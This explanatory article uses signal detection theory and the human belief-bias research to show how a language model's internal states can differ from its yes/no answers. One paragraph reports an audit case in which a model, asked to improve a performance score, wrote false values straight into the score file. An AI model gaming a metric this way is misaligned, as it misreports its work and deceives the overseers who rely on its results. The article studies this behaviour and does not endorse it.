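# Separating what a language model computes from what its output prior favours

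## How can a model compute one answer and give another?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. Most then train it further as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. A wrong answer often means that the model could not work out the question, but a model can also work out the right answer and give a different one. This can happen because it favours certain words whatever the question, or because the step from its internal calculations to words goes wrong.

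In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, to decode a word written in a cipher that moves every letter one place along the alphabet. The model correctly decoded the letters one by one as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but on the last line it gave the whole word as "infield".

This kind of pull is called the output prior, which is how strongly a model favours an answer before the content of the particular question is considered. Latent knowledge is information about the correct answer in a model's internal states, whether or not the model's answer shows it. In the cipher example, the correct letters are visible on the page. Usually they are not, and the evaluator has to examine the model's internal states.

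### From a prompt to an answer

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Llama 3 went wrong at the first token of its answer, where "infidel" begins with "inf" and "infield" begins with the likelier "in".) Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers changes step by step. The list at one position after one layer is an internal state. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each state has 3,584 numbers.

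Two kinds of component do the work inside a layer. Attention brings in information from other positions in the prompt. A feed-forward network then transforms what has gathered at each position, and often supplies remembered facts. Both add their output to the state and leave the rest in place, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can write the state as a running sum:

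state after layer ℓ = starting state + everything the components have added up to layer ℓ

A result that an early layer adds can therefore remain in the state many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and that the answer comes from the state at the last position after the last layer. If a prompt presents a statement and then asks whether it is true, whatever the model has worked out about the statement can affect the answer only if it reaches that last position.

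The model compares its final state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. For each token, it multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. The total is the token's logit, its score as the next piece of text. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program then takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Readout means this whole step from internal states to an answer.

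For a yes/no question, the logit margin summarizes the readout in one number, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Softmax exponentiates both scores and divides them by the same total, so the margin also equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 for "yes". If the program always picks the more likely of the two words, it answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero.

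Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the margin as *m* = *u* · *h*, where *h* is the final state and *u* is the stored vector for "yes" minus the stored vector for "no". Only one weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in *h* reaches the answer, and the answer keeps only the sign of that sum. There is a lot of room to lose things. (All this assumes that the model answers with one of the two words. In free text it may write something else, and Laubrock left out of the statistical comparisons any condition in which the two answer words together held less than 30% of the probability.)

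To find out what else a state contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses internal states to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. They fit it on labelled examples and test it on new ones.

### Evidence plus a constant

Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule starts with prior odds and updates them on the evidence. In logarithms the update is an addition, and the same form describes a model's margin on a yes/no question:

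margin = evidence from the question + bias

The evidence term is what the question's content contributes. The bias is what would remain if the content favoured neither answer, and it is the simplest form of the output prior. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, give a general version for any number of answers, in which the observed log-ratio between two answers is the sum of a prior shared by all prompts, evidence specific to the prompt, and noise. They tested it on a task where the evidence term should be zero. Three small models received random strings of letters and had to name the cipher shift that had produced them. Each model clearly favoured some shifts over others, although a random string is no evidence for any of the 26, and the favoured shifts differed between models. Cheng and colleagues treat this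 prior as a summary of behaviour and do not suppose that the model stores it or carries out Bayesian inference.

Suppose a model is asked whether each statement in a set is true, and half of them are. The evidence is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, and the bias towards "yes" is +3. Adding the two gives margins of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones. Both are above zero, so the model always answers "yes" and scores 50%, which is chance. But every true statement has a higher margin than every false one, so raising the threshold for "yes" from 0 to 3 would make every answer correct. Psychologists measure how well the margins separate true from false statements as sensitivity (*d'*), and where the threshold sits as criterion (*c*). In this example, sensitivity is perfect and the criterion is badly placed.

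Adding a constant to every margin can never change their order, because the constant cancels out of the difference between any two. If false statements get higher margins than true ones, then, as Laubrock points out, a constant bias can't explain it, and the evidence itself must push the answer in the wrong direction.

The effect of a constant bias also depends on the strength of the evidence. With evidence of +10 and −10, the same bias of +3 gives margins of 13 and −7, so the model makes no mistakes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports this pattern for moral dilemmas. When a model clearly favoured one verdict, it gave the same answer to paired versions of a dilemma and the bias disappeared, but near a tie its answers to the pair differed widely, in a consistent direction. A test made of easy questions can therefore make a heavily biased model look neutral.

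Real models behave as if they carried such constants. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) averaged the log-probability of each answer word over 100 questions, with each answer correct equally often, and subtracted these averages from the model's scores on the remaining questions. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, from 59.0% to about 88% on yes/no questions about short stories. The correction added no information about the stories, so the model's original scores must already have contained the information behind most of that accuracy.

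The bias is constant only for a given model, set of questions and prompt format. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction to another dataset, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 22% of cases, and in about 10% when they applied it to another model or prompt format. The direction of the bias can also differ between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

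### Where a wrong answer can come from

The simplest explanation is that the model computed nothing useful. Villuri and colleagues tested whether a model could verify an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the margins of a small Qwen model scored 0.54 on AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on the model's states scored 0.58, so the states held almost no useful information that a probe this simple could find.

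Alternatively, the model may have computed the answer, but a constant bias outweighed it, as in the example with margins of 4 and 2. Villuri and colleagues describe such a model, which answered YES to all 1,200 questions about logical arguments.

The readout can also fail in ways that no constant describes. It may miss the relevant part of the state, giving true and false statements the same margin even though a probe separates them easily. It may also reverse the ranking, giving false statements higher margins than true ones. When Villuri and colleagues had a larger Qwen model answer with the arbitrary letters A and B, its margins reached an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Laubrock found a reversal with ordinary answer words, for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A probe on the base version of Apertus,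 an open model, separated true from false without error, but the model's own answers ranked false statements above true ones.

Finally, a model may state something that it represents as false. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the company's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file directly. While it typed the false values, an internal pattern that Anthropic links to the word "manipulation" was active. Reading this as a sign of intent is an interpretation, but the pattern suggests that the model's internal states included some assessment of the act that its written output left out.

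In the worked example, with a bias of +3 throughout, the explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | Does a probe separate true from false? | Margin for true / false | Answers | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model computed nothing | no | 3 / 3 | yes / yes | more ability |
| Bias outweighs the evidence | yes | 4 / 2 | yes / yes | a corrected threshold |
| The readout misses the evidence | yes | 3 / 3 | yes / yes | access to the states, or training that repairs the readout |
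| The readout reverses the evidence | yes | 2 / 4 | yes / yes | training that repairs the readout |
| The model states what it represents as false | yes | varies with the situation | vary with the situation | finding out what prompts the false statement |

The answers in the first four rows are identical, so counting correct answers cannot distinguish these cases. An evaluator can identify simple bias and reversal from the margins, but needs the internal states to distinguish a model that computed nothing from one whose readout misses what it computed.

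The right response to a wrong answer depends on its cause. A model that computed nothing needs better training, or room to reason in writing before it answers. A model with a constant bias already has the ability, and a score of 50% understates it. A model that asserts what it represents as false gives reason to doubt its other answers too, including the correct ones. An evaluator can mistake a bias towards "yes" for a lie as easily as for ignorance. Average accuracy can also mislead, because a model that always answers "yes" scores 90% on a test where "yes" is correct nine times in ten, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* computes accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and takes the lower figure.

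### Decodable and used

A probe that predicts the truth from a model's states shows that the information can be decoded from them. Showing that the model uses this information to produce its answer requires different evidence.

Even decodability takes some care to establish. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the prompt fully determines the states of a deterministic model. The states therefore contain no information that the prompt lacks, though they can make the prompt's information more accessible. A powerful enough classifier could solve the question itself from a state in which it is still unsolved, and would then appear to have found the answer there. Researchers keep probes simple to avoid this, and Villuri and colleagues build the same limit into their definitions. In their terms, a model "knows" whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear probe can predict validity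 from its states, and "expresses" it to the degree that its answer predicts validity.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues' probe was highly accurate when the training and test questions shared answer words, but its accuracy fell to nearly 0% when the test answers were new, which means that the probe had learned the task from its own training examples. Barez and colleagues recommend a further control, a second probe trained on random labels. Only accuracy above that of the second probe is evidence about the model.

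To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's states and check whether the answer changes. They can remove the component of a state that lies along the probe's direction, copy that component in from another prompt (patching), or add a vector that pushes the state one way (steering). In an Anthropic experiment, Claude was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answered 8. A pattern for "spider" appeared in its states, although the prompt doesn't contain the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. If the pattern had only reflected a calculation done elsewhere, replacing it would have left the answer at 8.

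Whether a model uses an internal representation can depend on the task. Anthropic replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way while Claude worked on a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish.

The features a probe uses may overlap little with those that determine the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer falsely. They broke the model's internal states into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly they affected the margin between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked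 high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random features. In one sample of 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, so the intervention had shifted the margin without making the model more accurate.

A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that if the answer survives the removal of some information, the model may hold a second copy of that information or reach the answer by another route. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. The model flagged 65 of the hazardous cases, while a probe on its states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Their most successful attempt to steer the model with such information corrected 19 of the 79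 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 that it had previously detected.

The model may have the knowledge but be unable to act on it. However, part of the probe's 0.98 score may reflect differences in where the cases came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages, so a probe that recognised only the source of a case would score about 0.83.

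Sometimes the intervention fails. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to steer a model towards another final answer while it reasoned in writing. The method failed its advance check, and the paper reports the result as uninterpretable, with no causal conclusion either way. A second, exploratory intervention changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention.

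## How did psychologists separate reasoning from response bias?

Someone who calls an invalid argument valid may have reasoned badly, or may simply be inclined to say "valid". Psychologists who study human reasoning faced this problem decades before language model researchers did, and they have mostly had to work from people's answers, whereas researchers can change a language model's internal states. To separate the two explanations, psychologists borrowed signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty already used to study perception and memory. A long dispute about whether people's beliefs impair their reasoning depended largely on the theory's assumptions.

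### Two distributions and a threshold

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Suppose a person judges a series of arguments, half of them valid. Signal detection theory treats the person's impression of each argument's strength as a single number. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. In the theory, the person says "valid" whenever the number exceeds a threshold. The hit rate (*H*) is the share of valid arguments the person calls valid, and the false-alarm rate (*FA*) is the share of invalid arguments the person calls valid.

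In the simplest version, the strengths of valid and invalid arguments follow two bell-shaped normal distributions with the same spread. Take that spread (one standard deviation) as the unit, and place zero halfway between the two averages. The valid arguments then centre on *d'*/2, the invalid ones on −*d'*/2, and the threshold sits at *c*:

*H* = Φ(*d'*/2 − *c*)

*FA* = Φ(−*d'*/2 − *c*)

Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Its inverse, *z*, turns a proportion back into a position, so *z*(.50) = 0, *z*(.90) = 1.28 and *z*(.10) = −1.28. Applying *z* to both equations and then subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity. Adding them gives the criterion. These are the formulas that Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, set out for judgments of validity:

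*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)] / 2

Suppose one person accepts 90% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones, while another accepts 50% and 10%. Both are right 70% of the time and have a *d'* of 1.28, because 1.28 − 0 and 0 − (−1.28) both equal 1.28. But *c* is −0.64 for the first person and +0.64 for the second. They tell valid from invalid equally well and differ only in how readily they say "valid".

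A *c* of zero means the person makes both kinds of error equally often. It is a statistical reference point, and a person's *c* can differ from zero even when they have no opinion about an argument's content.

The formulas fail at the extremes. If a respondent accepts everything, *H* and *FA* are both 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. This happened with the language model that answered YES to all 1,200 questions about logical arguments. Its yes-or-no answers alone give no usable *d'*, so an evaluator needs a more finely graded measure.

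### More than one threshold

A pair of rates describes a person at one threshold. If the person relaxes the threshold step by step, hits and false alarms both rise, and plotting one against the other traces the ROC curve. (The initials stand for "receiver operating characteristic".) Here is the curve for a *d'* of 1.28, at four thresholds:

| Threshold (*c*) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits minus false alarms | Accuracy |
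|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.64 | .50 | .10 | .40 | 70% |
| 0 | .74 | .26 | .48 | 74% |
| −0.64 | .90 | .50 | .40 | 70% |
| −1.28 | .97 | .74 | .23 | 62% |

All four points lie on one curve, bowed towards the top left of the plot, where hits are high and false alarms low. A change in bias moves a person along the curve, whereas better discrimination lifts the whole curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is .82 here, regardless of the threshold.

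Experimenters can get several points on the curve by asking for a confidence rating after each answer, without persuading anyone to change their standards. Trippas and colleagues combined "valid" or "invalid" with three levels of confidence, which gave six ordered responses and therefore five thresholds. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the strictest point. Adding the moderately confident ones gives the next, and so on. A language model's logit margin can be used in the same way as these ratings, with much finer steps.

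The extra points also let researchers test the assumption that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in strength, which a single pair of rates cannot test. Suppose the strengths of invalid arguments average 0 with a spread of 1, and those of valid arguments average 1.5 with a spread of 1.5. A threshold at 0 produces a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .50, so *d'* is 1.0. Raising the threshold to 1.5 changes the rates to .50 and .07 and increases *d'* to 1.5, even though the person's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments has not changed.

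The remedy is a measure called *d*ₐ, which takes the ratio of the two spreads into account:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* · *z*(*FA*)]

Here *s* is the spread for invalid arguments divided by the spread for valid ones. Researchers estimate *s* from the slope of the ROC curve after applying *z* to both axes. In the example, *s* is 2/3 and *d*ₐ is 1.18 at either threshold. When the spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and *d*ₐ equals *d'*.

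Forced choice avoids the threshold altogether. The experimenter shows a valid and an invalid argument together and asks which one is valid. A person who picks whichever seems stronger never has to decide how strong is strong enough, and a general readiness to say "valid" helps both arguments equally. The share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve, even if the distributions are not normal. The person in the table, who scores 74% at best when judging arguments one at a time, would therefore choose correctly 82% of the time. (A preference for the argument on the left could still distort the result, so the valid one has to appear equally often on each side.)

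### The syllogism experiments

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, built the design that most later work has used. They wrote syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and crossed validity with believability. In their first experiment each of 24 students judged four arguments, one of each kind, and each argument came inside a short prose passage. With the passages removed and the wording slightly simplified, one set looked like this:

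| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92% accepted** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **46% accepted** |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92% accepted** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **8% accepted** |

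The argument at the top left is valid because the cheap addictive things cannot be cigarettes. The argument below it has the same conclusion, but there the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Yet 22 of the 24 students accepted the conclusion, which is true in the real world.

Later authors usually give figures of 89% for valid and believable arguments, 71% for invalid and believable ones, 56% for valid and unbelievable ones, and 10% for invalid and unbelievable ones. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning*, list them as overall means. They match the average of all three experiments, weighted by the number of students in each (24, 64 and 32), and do not come from any single experiment.

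Evans and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. People often read "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A", so the premises used only "no" and "some", which mean the same when A and B are swapped. In the second experiment, some students saw the premises without the surrounding passage and others did not have to explain their answers, but the pattern remained. In the third, they told students to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 6% of those with unbelievable ones.

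Both validity and believability raised acceptance, as expected, but theorists focused on how the two interacted. People seemed to reason better about conclusions they disbelieved. In the pooled figures, validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable (from 10% to 56%) but by only 18 when it was believable (from 71% to 89%).

Several theories try to explain this. According to selective scrutiny, people accept conclusions they believe and check the logic only when they don't believe the conclusion. In mental-model theory, people build a mental picture of the premises and look for a counterexample only if the conclusion is unbelievable. In the misinterpreted-necessity account, people reason about the premises but rely on belief when a conclusion is possible but not certain. All three theories predict that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments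 better when the conclusions are unbelievable.

Evans and colleagues also recorded what students said while they worked. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, students who mentioned only the conclusion sided with belief 70% of the time, while those who went from the premises to the conclusion did so 30% of the time. The comments therefore gave some information about how the students had reasoned, but they were not fully reliable. Students who sided with belief tended to cite irrelevant information, and Evans and colleagues read some of these comments as rationalizations of an answer already chosen.

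Confidence ratings also provided evidence. If people accept believable conclusions without looking at the premises, validity should not affect how confident they are in those conclusions. Quayle and Ball found that people were more confident in their answers to valid arguments than to invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. This counts against selective scrutiny, at least in its pure form.

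### A difference that a threshold can create

Comparing 46 points with 18 treats hits minus false alarms as a measure of reasoning. Psychologists call the difference between the two (46 − 18 = 28) the interaction index. The table of thresholds above shows that this index can change when only the response threshold changes. If people discriminate equally well in both conditions, with a *d'* of 1.28, but use a neutral threshold for unbelievable conclusions and a lenient one, at −0.64, for believable conclusions, hits minus false alarms is .48 for the unbelievable conclusions and .40 for the believable ones. The 8-point difference looks like a loss in reasoning, but comes only from the change in threshold. With the lenient threshold at −1.28, the spurious loss grows to 25 points, nearly as large as the 28 in the data of Evans and colleagues.

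Subtraction works only if the ROC is a straight line on which hits and false alarms rise by equal amounts. On a bowed curve, the difference shrinks as the threshold moves away from neutral in either direction. Thresholds of +0.64 and −0.64 both give .40 because they are equally far from neutral, but the index goes wrong when one threshold is further from neutral than the other. Percentage correct has the same flaw because, with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, it is the same difference on another scale. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that collecting more data only makes the false difference look more secure.

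Using *d'* does not remove the effect from the original results. The pooled rates give a *d'* of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. Both pairs of rates can lie on a single ROC curve only if valid arguments vary about 1.7 times as much in strength as invalid ones. These figures are rough because they combine different people and problems, but they show why the debate moved on to the shape of the curve. Evans and colleagues could not measure that shape because they collected only yes/no answers.

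### Is belief bias only a response bias?

In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit reported three experiments in which people judged syllogisms and then rated their confidence. In one, the researchers also varied the proportion of valid arguments, as a second way to move people's thresholds. All the ROC curves were bowed. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on much the same curve, but the believable ones were further along it, with more hits and more false alarms. Dube and colleagues concluded that believability changes how willing people are to accept an argument but not their ability to judge it, which would mean that the theories of the previous three decades had been explaining an artefact.

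Their main target was a model that Klauer, Musch and Naumer had published in 2000. In that model, people do not sense degrees of strength. They either detect an argument's status, with probability *D*, or they guess, saying "valid" with probability *g*. If *D* is the same for valid and invalid arguments, then

*H* = *D* + (1 − *D*)*g*

*FA* = (1 − *D*)*g*

and the difference between them is *D*, whatever the guessing rate. Subtracting false alarms from hits would then be exactly the right thing to do.

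The results from the two people in the first worked example cannot show which model is true. With *D* at .40, the detection model reproduces their rates of .90/.50 and .50/.10 exactly, using guessing rates of 5/6 and 1/6. The models differ on a person between these two, who has no lean either way. The detection model predicts rates of .70 and .30 for that person, while signal detection theory predicts .74 and .26. Detecting such a small difference takes a lot of data or some other way of tracing the curve.

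In 2011, Klauer and Kellen objected that using confidence ratings to trace the curve favoured the signal detection model. A detection model can also produce a bowed curve from ratings if people who detect an argument's status do not always report the highest confidence. They argued that the ROC for plain "valid" or "invalid" answers was straight. Their revised model, in which believability affected both reasoning and bias, fitted Dube and colleagues' data somewhat better than the signal detection model did. Trippas, Handley and Verde recount that Dube and colleagues answered with simulations showing that the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible and could have fitted many other patterns of data too.

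Forced choice avoided the dispute about curves. If two arguments have equally believable conclusions, a readiness to accept believable ones cannot favour either. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people which of two syllogisms was valid. The first two experiments found no effect of belief, as the response-bias account predicts. When the display was changed so that people could view only one set of premises, an effect appeared in that experiment and two more. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, interprets the results of this method as compatible with better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions. When both arguments are fully visible, people can compare them directly, which is a different task from judging one argument at a time. A null result in forced choice may therefore mean that the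 task changed how people reasoned as well as removing the response bias.

### Who reasons better about conclusions they disbelieve?

The effect of belief on reasoning also varied between people. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (2014) summarizes an earlier experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde in which believability always shifted response bias, but affected accuracy only when the reasoners had higher cognitive ability, the syllogisms were complex, and there was no time limit.

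A later experiment shows what this looks like in numbers. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas and colleagues gave 64 syllogisms to each of 76 students, half of whom read them in an ordinary font and half in a faint, ornate one. They measured ability with a short test of abstract pattern problems. These are the results for the ordinary font:

| Students | *d*ₐ, believable | *d*ₐ, unbelievable | Criterion, believable | Criterion, unbelievable |
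|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ability | 1.00 | 1.48 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| Lower ability | 0.56 | 0.60 | −0.79 | +0.24 |

Students with higher ability hardly moved their threshold (measured by *c*ₐ, the version of *c* that allows for unequal spreads), but discriminated better when the conclusion was unbelievable. Those with lower ability discriminated about equally well in both conditions and moved their threshold by a full unit. An average over the whole class would obscure this difference. However, the two groups had only 38 students in total, and when the font was hard to read, the higher-ability students no longer discriminated better on unbelievable conclusions (0.74 for believable, 0.76 for unbelievable).

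Across all 76 students, the criterion was −0.62 for believable conclusions and +0.14 for unbelievable ones. Quayle and Ball also tested conclusions that people had no opinion about, such as one about teachers who are not poets, and their evidence suggested that belief bias is mainly a tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions. The two results are compatible if people lean towards answering "valid" in general, because the criterion for believable conclusions could then be strongly negative even if belief had little effect on it. Only a test with neutral content shows where a person's threshold sits when belief plays no part.

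By 2018 there were enough studies with confidence ratings for a meta-analysis, and Trippas, Kellen and colleagues collected 22 of them, published and unpublished, with 993 participants. They suspected that earlier analyses had gone wrong by pooling people's answers before calculating anything. The two people in the worked example, with rates of .90/.50 and .50/.10, show how this happens. Each has a *d'* of 1.28, but their average rates of .70/.30 give a *d'* of only 1.05.

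Pooling can also distort the shape of the curve. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues describe a case in which half the valid arguments are easy, with an average strength of 3, and half are hard, with an average of 1. Every distribution has a spread of 1. An analyst who cannot tell the easy arguments from the hard ones would estimate a spread of 1.32 for valid arguments and conclude that *d'* was unusable.

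The meta-analysis therefore estimated differences between people, between forms of syllogism and between studies together. The spreads for valid and invalid arguments were then almost equal. When the researchers deliberately pooled the data within each study, the ratio of the two spreads rose to 1.21 for unbelievable conclusions, so pooling caused at least some of the unequal spread in earlier work.

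They checked this with a different task. They showed 125 people two, three or four arguments with abstract content and asked them to find either the one valid argument or the one invalid argument. If the ROC curve is symmetric, as equal spreads imply, both tasks should be equally hard. People found the valid argument among two, three and four on 64%, 43% and 38% of trials, and the invalid one on 60%, 43% and 34%. The statistical comparison strongly favoured no difference. For ordinary syllogism experiments, then, *d'* seems to be good enough after all, provided that the analyst doesn't pool people first. (One study of very easy syllogisms, where people made few mistakes, was an exception.)

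Average discrimination was practically the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The data were about seven times as probable under a model in which the difference in *d*ₐ was within 0.01 of zero as under one that allowed a difference of any size. This analysis is more careful than Dube and colleagues' and strongly supports their conclusion about the average reasoner, but it provides much less evidence about any particular reasoner.

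In one of the 22 studies, 182 of the participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. (If 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how long do 5 workers need for 5 widgets? The answer is 100 days.) The 111 people who solved at least one problem had a *d'* of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who solved none, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55.

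In this study, the weighted average still favours unbelievable conclusions by about 0.26, because the first group's difference is large and the second group's is tiny. The two groups therefore don't cancel each other out, although Trippas, Kellen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of reasoner may do so in an average. Other studies must contribute to the overall null result, perhaps ones with fewer reflective reasoners or harder conditions.

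A raw difference in acceptance rates is not evidence about reasoning until someone has checked the shape of the ROC curve. Believable conclusions reliably make people more willing to accept arguments, valid or not. They do not make people in general worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, though they probably do for some people on some tasks.

### A moving threshold or moving evidence?

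A believable conclusion might make an argument seem stronger, whether or not it is valid. Klauer and Kellen raised this argument-strength account in their reply, and Singmann and Kellen later developed it. Calling belief bias a response bias suggests instead that it happens after the person has weighed the argument, when they decide how much strength is enough, but the ROC curves do not show that it happens at this later step.

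The two accounts give the same predictions because an answer depends only on the distance between the evidence and the threshold. If invalid arguments have an average strength of −0.64, valid ones average +0.64, and the threshold is lowered from 0 to −0.64, the hit rate is .90 and the false-alarm rate is .50. The rates are the same if the threshold stays at 0 and every argument's strength rises by 0.64, so that the averages become 0 and 1.28. Confidence ratings do not help, because a uniform rise in strength has the same effect on them as an equal drop in all five thresholds. The same problem arises for a language model's margin, which Section 1 wrote as evidence plus a bias. If the bias depends on the content of the question, it cannot be separated from the evidence using the margin alone.

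The problem is worse if the threshold moves from one item to the next. If it varies at random, with as much spread as the evidence, the added noise lowers a *d'* of 1.28 to a measured 0.91, and the person seems worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones than their evidence allows. A threshold that was lower for valid arguments than for invalid ones would make them seem better at it. Signal detection theory can separate sensitivity from bias only because it assumes that the threshold stays fixed within each condition.

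People may not change their thresholds so readily. Most experiments mix believable and unbelievable conclusions in random order, so on the response-bias account people must reset their threshold with nearly every argument. Research on recognition memory suggests that people can do this but often don't. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, therefore ran the experiment in two ways, with 38 students judging both kinds of conclusion in one version, and 40 judging only believable conclusions and 39 only unbelievable ones in the other.

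Their reasoning was as follows. If believability raises the apparent strength of every argument, someone who sees only believable conclusions has no reason to place the threshold unusually low relative to those arguments. They should put it in the same relative position as someone who sees only unbelievable ones, and the belief bias should disappear. It did not:

| Design | Conclusions | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
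|---|---|---|---|
| Same students judged both | believable | .83 | .56 |
| | unbelievable | .71 | .37 |
| Separate groups | believable | .82 | .58 |
| | unbelievable | .75 | .34 |

Stephens and colleagues fitted a signal detection model in which people first decide on validity and then base their confidence on a noisy memory of the argument's strength. In both designs, the model needed different thresholds for believable and unbelievable conclusions, but not different levels of discrimination. In the journal version, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019), they again concluded that people require less evidence to accept a syllogism when they believe its conclusion.

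The experiment makes the response-bias account more plausible but is not decisive. When the same students judged both kinds of conclusion, a model with fixed thresholds and shifting argument strength also fitted the data acceptably. The case against argument strength therefore depends on the results from separate groups, and on the assumption that each group set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw. However, all the students had first practised on four arguments with abstract content, and they might have carried a fixed standard over from those. If they did, stronger-seeming arguments would have produced the same belief bias in separate groups.

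The finding of equal discrimination also depends on the model. Applying the plain formula to the rates for the separate groups gives a *d'* of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues had the full range of confidence ratings, which is better evidence than one pair of rates. Still, someone could use the same table to argue that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve.

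## Do language models show belief bias, and where does it arise?

Language models make many of the mistakes that students make with syllogisms. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models the same reasoning problems. On syllogisms, both were clearly more accurate when the content supported the logic. On a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, both did well and content mattered little. Researchers who study models usually call the influence of content on reasoning a content effect, and most measure it as a difference in accuracy, a kind of measure that caused serious problems in the human experiments.

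### When logic and plausibility conflict

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and asked whether each conclusion followed. Logic and plausibility agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid argument has an unbelievable one. In the other two cases they conflict. On average, the models scored 10.8 percentage points higher when the two agreed, but the models varied widely:

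| Model | Agree | Conflict | Gap (points) | Gap expected from a general lean alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99.2% | +0.9 | under 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

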